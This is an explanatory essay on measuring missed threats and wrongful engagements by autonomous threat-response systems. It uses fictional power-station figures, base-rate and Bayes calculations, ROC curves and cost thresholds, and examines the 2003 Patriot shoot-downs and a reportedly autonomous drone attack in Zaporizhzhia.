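# Scoring autonomous systems on unfamiliar threats: missed threats and wrongful engagements

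## What decision is being scored, and what are the two errors?

An autonomous threat-response system detects threats and can act against them without a person approving each action. Some warships, for example, carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. Such a system has to decide whether each object it encounters is a threat, and it can err by failing to act against a real threat or by attacking something harmless. Scoring the system means measuring how often it makes each error. This is hardest for objects its builders didn't anticipate, because most of the evidence that the system works comes from objects they did.

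The same problem occurs outside the military. A network defence tool may lock out an intruder or an employee with a new laptop, a bank's fraud filter may stop a thief or a customer on holiday, and a car's emergency brake may react to a child or a plastic bag.

### From sensor reading to action

The decision runs in a loop. A sensor picks up an object, perhaps as a radar return or a warm patch in an infrared image, and software turns the reading into a score that rises as the object looks more like a threat. The system then compares the score with a threshold, which people usually fix in advance. It holds, taking no action against the object, if the score is below the threshold, and engages by firing, blocking or disabling if the score is above it. Many designs add a middle band of scores in which the system refers the decision to a person. The loop repeats with each new reading, so an object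 that scored too low at ten kilometres may cross the threshold at four.

Military engineers call the sensing and scoring part automatic target recognition. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, describes a standard design in two stages. A prescreener picks out anomalies, then a classifier rejects harmless look-alikes, known as clutter, and can assign what is left to target categories. The output is a list of locations and categories with a probability estimate for each. Testers can measure the two stages separately or treat the system as a black box and look only at its inputs and outputs. The black box is better for counting missed threats and wrongful attacks, because a hostile drone gets through whichever stage rejects it.

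The same chapter uses the term "aided" target recognition for designs that keep a person in the decision, and it suggests that the term fits most systems. A false alarm on an operator's screen wastes some of the operator's attention, but it destroys something if the software directly controls a gun.

This applies however the software learned. Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the three main types of machine learning all rely on some sort of pattern or classification, so an autonomous weapon can deliver its promised precision only if someone has first sorted potential targets into categories. Their white paper is advocacy and illustrates risks with made-up scenarios rather than test results, but this point seems right, and it's why the ordinary tools for scoring classifiers apply to weapons.

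"Escalate" can mean two very different things. In a call centre or a security operations room, it means passing a case to somebody with more authority. In military and diplomatic usage, it means using more force, as when Colijn and Podar warn that a weapon that misidentifies its targets could escalate a conflict. Passing a case up is often the most cautious thing a system can do, while using more force is the least cautious. A claim that a system "escalated correctly in 95% of cases" is therefore close to useless unless the reader knows which meaning is intended. Using "refer" for the first and "engage" for the second avoids the confusion.

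### Four outcomes and four fractions

Every case is either a threat or benign, whatever score the software gives it. Unless it refers the case, the system either engages or holds. Engaging a threat is correct, and so is holding on a benign case. Holding on a threat is a miss, or false negative, and engaging a benign case is a false engagement, or false positive.

Suppose a system defends a fixed site, such as a power station, and in one year its sensors record 100,000 aerial tracks, each the record of one object's movement. Most of the tracks are familiar, meaning that they belong to a kind represented in the system's development, such as airliners, flocks of birds or common models of attack drone. A few are novel, meaning that their kind was not represented. A novel threat might be an attack drone with a new airframe, and a novel benign track might be a new make of crop-sprayer. These figures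 are fictional.

| Kind of track | Tracks in the year | Engaged | Held | Share engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar threats | 80 | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Novel threats | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Familiar benign tracks | 99,000 | 99 | 98,901 | 0.1% |
| Novel benign tracks | 900 | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| All tracks | 100,000 | 228 | 99,772 | |

Four fractions describe a year like this one. Added up over familiar and novel tracks, they are:

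- Detection rate: threats engaged divided by all threats, or 84/100 = 84%. The miss rate is the remaining 16%.
- False-engagement rate: benign cases engaged divided by all benign cases, or 144/99,900, about 0.14%.
- Base rate: threats divided by all cases, or 100/100,000 = 0.1%.
- Precision: threats engaged divided by all engagements, or 84/228, which comes to about 37%.

The denominators of these measures are easy to confuse. The detection rate is a share of actual threats, the false-engagement rate is a share of actual non-threats, and precision is a share of the system's engagements.

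The overall rates of 84% and 0.14% also hide the most important result in the table, which is that the system makes both errors much more often on novel tracks. It engages 95% of familiar threats but only 40% of novel ones, and its false-engagement rate rises from 0.1% on familiar benign tracks to 5% on novel ones. Novel tracks make up less than 1% of the year's traffic, yet they account for 12 of the 16 misses and 45 of the 144 false engagements.

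Calculating any of these fractions requires knowing what each case truly was. Engineers call this reference information ground truth. In a field test, it can come from a GPS transponder on every target vehicle. But when analysts mark by hand which parts of an image show a target, *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the result as "more realistically expert opinion, rather than absolute omnipotent truth".

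The testers also have to agree on rules for counting, such as how near a reported position must be to the true one to count as a detection, and whether one truck that appears in two images is one target or two (usually two, according to the chapter). These rules can change the score a lot. One common rule excuses the system for failing to detect targets that were out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. That is fair in a purchasing test, where the seller promised performance only under stated conditions, but it's a bad rule for judging performance against unfamiliar threats, because a threat that is hidden or looks unfamiliar is exactly what a competent enemy would send. If the testers in the fictional example found reasons to excuse the 12 novel threats the system missed, the detection rate would rise from 84% to about 95% with no change to the system.

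The word "target" can also mislead. The chapter defines it as "any object of military interest", a much wider group than threats. A parked enemy lorry is a target but may be threatening nobody. A score for finding targets therefore measures how well a system finds the things on somebody's list, not whether those things are hostile.

### Why neither rate means anything alone

A system that never misses a threat is easy to build, because it can simply engage everything. At the fictional power station, it would stop all 100 threats, for a detection rate of 100%, but it would also fire on 99,900 benign tracks, including airliners. It is just as easy to build a system that never harms anything benign, because it can simply never engage. Its false-engagement rate would be zero, but it would let all 100 threats through.

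Both of these systems show the problem with quoting only one rate. The same problem arises with a less extreme system that ignores its sensors and engages a random 95% of tracks. Its detection rate is 95%, the same as the figure for familiar threats in the table, but it would also engage about 94,900 benign tracks a year. The detection rate alone can't distinguish a system that recognises threats from one that engages most tracks regardless of what they are.

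Real systems fall between these extremes, at a point set by the threshold. Lowering the threshold generally makes a system catch more threats but also hit more harmless things, and raising it reduces both. A seller who quotes only the detection rate or only the false-engagement rate can therefore make it as good as he likes by moving the threshold. Quoting both rates can also mislead if they come from different thresholds, so a usable score gives both from the same test at the same threshold.

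### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The first official count, from the regional governor Ivan Fedorov, was two dead and nine injured, as Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported, with no word about artificial intelligence. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation that put the deaths at three and described the drone as fully autonomous: people had sent it to the petrol station, and software had picked the object to strike. (The toll is not quite settled. The Guardian counted one death, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*.)

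The evidence for autonomy varies in strength, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian outlet, lets readers assess each piece separately. The American reporters themselves saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside each. Neither drone was the one that killed the three civilians.

Ukrainian investigators also reported that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They said the one that killed people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Officials said that drone's minicomputer was unencrypted, so specialists could view the terrain images it used for navigation and read the code, which they said showed what kinds of objects its makers had trained it to attack.

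The rest of the account is inference. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded the drone had guided itself throughout, based on the missing antennas, the cameras and the chip. The list of objects in the code led to a further inference that the drone was most likely targeting the station's propane tanks.

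Radio silence and a missing antenna are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. They are weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to a fixed point and explode there without choosing a target. The missing evidence comes from the code, but outsiders have only the officials' word for what the code contains.

Earlier reports fit the officials' account. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that three days before the attack, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said Russia had begun using large numbers of an autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood strike drone, in Zaporizhzhia. On 9 July, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed interception of one. But these claims also come from Ukrainian officials,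 so they aren't independent confirmation, and the public evidence supports little more than the description "reportedly autonomous".

If the account is right, the attack left the drone to choose its own target, a choice both armies had mostly kept for operators. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual arrangement, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and software only holds the lock for the final seconds. At Zaporizhzhia the operators designated an area and left the drone to find something in it that matched a category. The drone also had no radio link, so it could hold fire or engage, but it couldn't refer the decision to anyone. According to Digital Trends, Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and its former defence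 minister said those tests had killed no civilians.

The attack is hard to score because the result depends on whether the drone is judged against its makers' target list or against what was actually hostile. The drone never reached the propane tanks. According to Hindustan Times, it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, although Fedorov first said it struck the grounds of the petrol station. Suppose the software did pick out the tanks and the drone then flew badly. Judged against the list, the recognition was correct and the failure was in the flying. But propane tanks at a petrol station threaten nobody, so the list itself was wrong, and the drone would have made a false engagement even with perfect recognition and flying.

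No one can calculate an error rate from this one case either. That would require knowing how many objects the drones' software assessed during the attacks on the city, including those it passed over, and what each one was. The published accounts don't provide all of this information.

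## How does the rarity of real threats change what an alarm means?

How far to trust a system's alarms depends on how rare threats are, as well as on both of its error rates. (An alarm is any score above the threshold, whether the system then engages or only alerts a person.) The system at the fictional power station engages only 0.14% of benign tracks, but 144 of its 228 engagements in the year hit something harmless. Benign tracks outnumber threats there by 999 to one, so 0.14% of them is more than all the threats put together.

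### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the detection rate (D), the false-engagement rate (F) and the base rate (p). The calculation goes like this:

1. A share p of all tracks are threats, and the system engages a share D of those. Correct engagements therefore make up D × p of all tracks. At the power station that is 0.84 × 0.001 = 0.00084, or 84 tracks in 100,000.
2. The other 1 − p of tracks are benign, and the system engages a share F of those. False engagements therefore make up F × (1 − p) of all tracks, which is 0.00144, or 144 in 100,000.
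3. Precision is the correct engagements divided by all engagements:

precision = D × p / (D × p + F × (1 − p)) = 84 / (84 + 144) = 36.8%

Bayes' rule converts the chance that a threat triggers an alarm into the chance that an alarm means a threat. People tend to confuse the two because they ignore the base rate, which is how common threats are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill, along with 9,999 who are healthy. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

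The rule is simpler in odds. Before an alarm, the odds that a track at the power station is a threat are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by D/F, about 583, which gives 84 to 144. D/F therefore measures how strongly an alarm indicates a threat. It is 950 for familiar tracks (95% divided by 0.1%) and 8 for novel tracks (40% divided by 5%).

That is why only 8 of the system's 53 engagements of novel tracks hit threats, a precision of 15%, compared with 43% for familiar tracks. Threats are much more common among novel tracks (about 2%, compared with less than 0.1% of familiar tracks), but precision is still lower because an alarm on a novel track is much weaker evidence of a threat.

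### Correcting a test result for the field

Testers can't usually wait for real threats to appear at their natural rate, so they build a test set with plenty of them. If they tested the power station's system on equal numbers of threats and benign tracks, and it had the same error rates as in the year of operation, its precision would be 99.8%. The table applies the same two error rates to sets of 100,000 tracks containing different numbers of threats.

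| Threats per 100,000 tracks | Correct engagements | False engagements | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 144 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 84 | 144 | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 840 | 143 | 85% |
| 50,000 | 42,000 | 72 | 99.8% |

When the number of threats drops from 1,000 to ten, the number of harmless tracks the system hits barely changes. Precision falls sharply because there are so few threats to hit.

A buyer who knows D and F can put the expected base rate straight into Bayes' rule. If the seller gives only the precision and the make-up of the test set, the buyer can still correct it:

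field odds that an engagement is right = test odds that an engagement is right × (field odds of a threat ÷ test odds of a threat)

In the half-and-half test, the odds of a threat were 1 to 1 and the odds that an engagement was right were 583 to 1. Multiplying by the field odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 0.58 to 1, which is again a precision of 36.8%. If a seller rounds the test precision to 99.8%, the 583 to 1 becomes 499 to 1 and the corrected precision drops to 33%, so it's better to ask for the raw counts.

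The correction also assumes that D and F stay the same in the field. They won't if the field contains a larger share of novel cases than the test did, so familiar and novel cases need separate corrections.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision as a metric for detectors of rare events, but warns that precision is misleading when the test set contains too many of those events. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, cites a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks.

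*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that was run on live commands from many clients. It produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, which they later attributed to the base rate of malicious commands. They could have made the detector stricter, but at the risk of missing more attacks.

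### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson asked how low the false-alarm rate of an intrusion detector, software that watches a computer network for break-ins, would have to be for the detector to be useful. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Each day there are two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Intrusions therefore account for 20 in 1,000,000 records, a base rate of 0.002%.

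He then applied Bayes' rule. (He calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate", which is easy to confuse with the detection rate.) With a perfect detection rate and one false alarm per 100,000 benign events, precision is 66%. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so at that rate the security officer would face about 100 false alarms daily and at most two real ones.

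The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate at this site. Axelsson compared published test results with his target false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Several detectors missed it by a factor of 10 to 1,000, though a few came close.

Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were guesses, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With ten times as many intrusions, a detector that caught every one but had a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would still produce five false alarms for every real one. His argument is weaker on how many false alarms people will tolerate. He assumed that an officer could live with alarms that were wrong about half the time, but he had no experiments from computer security to support this. The studies he did have, of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, suggested that most operators would have lost faith in the device by that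 point.

One evaluation Axelsson reviewed, commissioned by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested several detectors on simulated network traffic. Their detection rates fell sharply on attacks they hadn't encountered before, but their false-alarm rates didn't rise. Axelsson suspected that the false-alarm result was an artefact, because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. He couldn't check, since US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. If he was right, the test measured misses on unfamiliar attacks but not false alarms on unfamiliar harmless traffic, and any precision calculated from it would be too high.

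Erbacher, at the US Army Research Laboratory, returned to the problem two decades later and found that false-alarm rates had improved tenfold at best, while data volumes had grown by much more. For a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, he assumed that 0.37% of data packets would trigger false alarms and that each analyst could check 12 alarms an hour. The network would then need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Real security teams don't inspect packets one at a time, and Erbacher offers the figure only as a guide to scale. Researchers still have to keep repeating the basic point, most recently in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), which applies it to detectors that use quantum machine learning.

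### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In computer security, a false alarm mostly wastes somebody's time. In air defence it can kill people.

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a classified report and published a summary.

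Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

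On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio challenges, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sent a challenge but got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the aircraft's IFF had a fault the airmen didn't know about, probably a power failure. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about the airspace.

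The British inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado. They reduce false engagements, but they also make a system more likely to miss a novel threat, such as a missile nobody expected Iraq to have.

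Accounts of the second shoot-down, that of an F/A-18, differ on what went wrong. According to the Board's summary, the system classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shoot-downs, gives a detailed account in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He describes a false missile track that investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference between radars.

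After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had ordered units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before anything fired. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

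The crews had mostly done what the Army had taught them. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew that hit the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

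It isn't clear how much a better-trained crew could have done. According to the British report, the Patriot crew in the Tornado incident had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. Hawley also reports that earlier operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this wasn't incorporated into the crews' training.

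The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF mode, which had also performed badly in training exercises, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted air-defence systems to share what they detect, and operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot batteries. Hawley quotes the full report as also recommending that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement.

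### Which denominator?

Two wrongful shoot-downs can look like almost perfect performance or like a scandal, depending on what they are divided by.

| Denominator | Number | Share that went wrong | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible radar observations of friendly aircraft | Millions | One in a million, if there were 2 million | How often the system errs per look |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 0.005% | A crew's risk on each flight |
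| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% | The chance that a given engagement is wrong |

All of these figures describe the same two events. The Board used the sorties and the possible observations to explain how very unlikely failures could still add up to deaths. Hawley used the 11 engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, and called the resulting 18% unacceptable. The 18% is the relevant figure for an officer deciding whether to let a Patriot fire automatically, because it is the share of engagements that were of friendly aircraft. Axelsson argued similarly that an intrusion detector's false alarms should be measured against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not the number of chances to raise a false alarm.

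But the share of engagements that were wrong, 18%, depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired only one missile at the defended areas and everything else had stayed the same, two engagements out of three would have been wrong. If it had fired 90 and Patriot had engaged them all, the share would have been about 2%. The rate of wrongful engagements per sortie would have been 0.005% in every case.

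Even that rate depends on what counts as an opportunity for error. Many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot radar. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the original mistake involved a track with no object behind it, so counting aircraft leaves out the kind of case that caused the accident.

The detection rate has the same weakness. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units held fire on six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. The detection rate is nine out of nine if those six are left out, but nine out of 15, or 60%, if every hostile missile counts as a threat, even though holding fire on a missile that will land in empty desert is surely the right decision.

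Readers need to check how each paper calculates its "false alarm rate", because the term has several meanings. Erbacher found published papers that define it as the share of benign cases that trigger an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, and even the share of attacks that a detector misses. Under those definitions, the power station's system has a false alarm rate of 0.14%, 63% or 16%, respectively.

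### The base rate of a threat nobody has met

All of these corrections need a base rate. Last year's records provide a rough one for a familiar threat, but they contain no cases of a novel threat, and that zero is very little help in predicting what will arrive tomorrow. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials reported large-scale use of the autonomous Molniya drone only three days before the petrol-station attack, so a base rate estimated from records a few months earlier would probably have been close to zero. Records can also omit threats that the system missed and nobody identified afterwards.

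An enemy can respond to a new defence by attacking more or less often, whereas a hospital's new test doesn't change the base rate of a disease. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that the likelihood of attack may be unknown in advance and can change while a detector is running. They add that an intruder will start by breaking the assumptions the detector relies on.

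A surge in novel threats is the simplest way for precision to rise while detection falls. Suppose an enemy sends 900 extra drones at the power station in a year, all of the novel kind. The system engages 40% of them, so it stops 444 threats out of 1,000 and still makes 144 false engagements. Its precision doubles, from 37% to about 76%, even though more than half of the threats get through. Applying Bayes' rule with the new base rate and the old pooled error rates would have predicted a precision of 85% and a detection rate of 84%.

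Decoys have the opposite effect. Suppose the enemy instead sends 1,000 drones that look just like its familiar attack drones, and the testers count them as benign because they are unarmed. The system engages 950 of them, and precision falls to 7%. The base rate across all tracks barely changes, from 0.1% to 0.099%, but the base rate among tracks that look like attack drones falls, and that is the rate that matters once the alarm has gone off.

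Nobody can know the base rate of a novel threat, so a single precision figure for novel cases is a guess, and a range is more honest. With 900 novel benign tracks in a year, the power station's precision on novel tracks would be 1.7% if there were two novel threats, 15% if there were 20, and 64% if there were 200. A factor of ten in each direction seems a reasonable minimum when an enemy controls the number of threats. Cárdenas and colleagues similarly propose graphs that let a buyer compare intrusion detectors over a wide range of attack rates and costs.

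Without predicting anything about the enemy, testers can also publish the base rate at which half of all engagements would be right, which is F/(D + F). It is 11% for the power station's novel tracks and 0.17% for all its tracks together. A commander who expects fewer than one in nine unfamiliar tracks to be hostile would know that most engagements of such tracks will be mistakes.

### When low precision is worth accepting

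Whether low precision is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a single missed missile could carry a chemical warhead into a barracks, a commander might reasonably accept several false engagements for each missile stopped. High precision alone doesn't make a detector good. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that a detector can maximise precision by cutting false alarms to zero, even if it then detects almost nothing.

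Overall precision can hide how many extra false engagements come with each extra threat stopped. Suppose the power station lowers its threshold and stops 90 threats instead of 84, while its false engagements rise from 144 to 744. Overall precision is now about 11%, which a nervous commander might accept. But the lower threshold added 600 false engagements, or 100 for each extra threat stopped. The commander should ask whether stopping six more threats justifies them.

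Hawley accepts that a system may need to run almost by itself in a saturation attack, when there are too many missiles for human operators to handle. The base rate of real threats is high in such an attack, so most engagements would be right even with the same error rates. This is the best military case for automatic fire, and it doesn't depend on accepting low precision. The Defense Science Board made much the same point about Patriot, whose largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

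False engagements can also lead to later misses. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of combat, and that it did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

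## How should a missed threat be weighed against a wrongful engagement?

Moving the threshold trades misses for false engagements, so somebody has to decide how many false engagements are worth accepting to prevent one miss. Signal detection theory describes the trade-offs possible with a given system. Engineers first developed it for radar in the Second World War, according to CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California that proposed using it in aviation security. The theory can't settle which trade-off is right, a choice CREATE calls "an inherently subjective value judgment".

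### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose the power station's engineers graphed the scores their software gave to benign tracks and, separately, those it gave to threats. Threats would mostly score higher, but the graphs would overlap, because some crop-sprayers look like attack drones. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this overlap with eye pressure, a sign of glaucoma. On their made-up scale, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50. A doctor who picks any cut-off between 10 and 40 will miss some glaucoma and flag some healthy eyes.

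Psychologists call the distance between the centres of the two graphs d′ ("d-prime") and measure it in standard deviations. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both graphs are bell curves of the same width. In that case, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, both error rates together are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-engagement rate)

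Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z of 50% is 0 and z of 95% is 1.64. For familiar tracks at the power station, d′ is 1.64 − (−3.09), or about 4.7. For novel tracks it is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4. A system that engaged at random would have a d′ of 0.

Moving the threshold changes both error rates but not d′. Plotting the detection rate against the false-engagement rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the system never engages, to the top right, where the system engages everything. The area under the curve is a common summary score. The table shows five points on the curve for the station's novel tracks, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The middle row is the current setting.

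| Novel benign tracks engaged | Novel threats engaged | False engagements in the year | Misses in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 1 | 19 |
| 1% | 18% | 9 | 16 |
| 5% | 40% | 45 | 12 |
| 20% | 71% | 180 | 6 |
| 60% | 95% | 540 | 1 |

The system catches 95% of familiar threats. To catch 95% of novel threats, it would have to fire on 60% of novel benign tracks. Changing the threshold won't fix this, because the software is worse at telling threats from benign tracks when both are novel than when both are familiar.

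A detector can catch more threats just by using a more lenient threshold, without getting better at recognising them. Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist reading mammograms. If she calls for follow-up whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%, she might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2%, she might catch 95% and alarm 50%. Her ability to recognise cancer has hardly changed, since d′ is about 1.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, but she would seem more skilful in the second to anyone who counted only the cancers she caught.

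The same paper describes a study that did find a real improvement. Six general radiologists read mammograms unaided, then again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. At a false-positive rate of 20%, their detection rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept detection at 67% and cut false positives to 8%. A seller who claims that an upgrade catches more threats should likewise have to show that it does so at an unchanged false-engagement rate.

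Calculating d′ this way assumes that the scores follow bell curves. Swets and colleagues say that real ROC curves vary somewhat in shape, though usually not by much. But a d′ calculated from a false-engagement rate of 0.1% is still sensitive to the assumption, because it depends on the far tail of the benign scores, where there are few tracks to check the curve's shape.

### The threshold that minimises cost

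Suppose a wrongful engagement causes a loss of 1 unit, a missed threat causes a loss of r units, and a correct decision causes no loss. The units could be money, lives or something less precise. A track has probability q of being a threat.

1. Engaging is a mistake only if the track is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × 1.
2. Holding is a mistake only if the track is a threat, so its expected cost is q × r.
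3. Engaging is cheaper when 1 − q is less than q × r, which means when q is greater than 1/(1 + r).

If a missed threat and a wrongful engagement are equally bad, the system should engage only things that are more likely than not to be threats. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should engage anything with more than a 10% chance of being one. The same rule applies outside the military. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual sequence. The paper mostly assumes that wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the software should keep one in only if the probability that this is the right choice is at least two-thirds.

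At the power station, 43% of alarms on familiar tracks are threats. Engaging every one of those alarms means 99 false engagements for 76 threats stopped, or about 1.3 per threat, so engaging is better than holding fire only if r is above about 1.3. On novel tracks, there are 45 false engagements for 8 threats stopped, so r has to be above about 5.6. The next table adds up a year's weighted errors under three policies.

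| Policy | False engagements | Misses | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 3 | Cost if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Engage familiar alarms only | 99 | 24 | 123 | 171 | 339 |
| Engage all alarms | 144 | 16 | 160 | 192 | 304 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the station would do better to switch the system off, even though it catches 84% of threats and engages only 0.14% of benign tracks. If a missed threat is between 1.3 and 5.6 times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the best of these policies is to engage familiar alarms and hold fire on novel ones. This policy assumes that the system can tell which tracks are novel. The comparison also leaves out the option of referring novel tracks to a person, which has its own drawbacks.

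An enemy who works out that the system holds on every novel alarm will send only new airframes. At r = 3, an increase from 20 to 38 novel threats a year would be enough to make engaging novel alarms the better choice again. A commander who adopts the middle policy therefore has to keep checking whether the threats have changed.

So far the threshold has stayed put and the only choice has been whether to act on its alarms. The owner can also move it. Swets and colleagues give the formula for where to put it, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived for radar-style signals in 1954. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best point on the ROC curve is where

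slope of the curve = odds against a threat ÷ r

The slope at any point is how many times more likely a threat is than a benign object to get exactly that score. At the station's current threshold, the bell curves give a slope of about 3.7 for novel tracks, where the odds against a threat are 45 to 1, so the threshold is optimal if r is 12. For familiar tracks, the slope is about 31 and the odds are 1,237.5 to 1, so the threshold is optimal if r is 40.

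These figures are higher than 5.6 and 1.3 because they describe the few weakest alarms above the threshold rather than the average alarm. The station's single threshold in effect means accepting up to 40 false engagements to stop one more familiar drone but only 12 to stop one more unfamiliar drone, and it's hard to think of a reason to want that difference.

### Finding the cost ratio

Correct decisions do sometimes cause harm. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows that the rule still holds if each error is scored by how much more harm it causes than the correct decision in the same case. Suppose a miss at the power station causes 60 units of harm and a false engagement causes 10, of which 8 come from wreckage falling on houses. Shooting down a real attack drone also drops wreckage on houses, so a miss is only 52 units worse than a correct engagement. The ratio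 is therefore 52 to 10, or 5.2, and the station should hold fire. Ignoring the wreckage from correct engagements would give a ratio of 6, which is enough to justify engaging novel alarms.

The rule also needs q to be a real probability. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the tracks it rates as 30% likely to be threats are threats. For a calibrated model, the threshold can follow directly from the costs, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this is useful because the owner knows how to move the threshold when the costs or the base rate change. If a system reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", it's enough to know how often each is right, so the 43% and 15% can stand in for q at the power station.

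Bad calibration on novel cases can reverse a decision. If the station's software gave every alarm a 43% chance of being a threat, because its makers had calibrated it on familiar tracks, that estimate would be above the 25% threshold for r = 3. The software would then engage novel tracks that have only a 15% chance of being threats.

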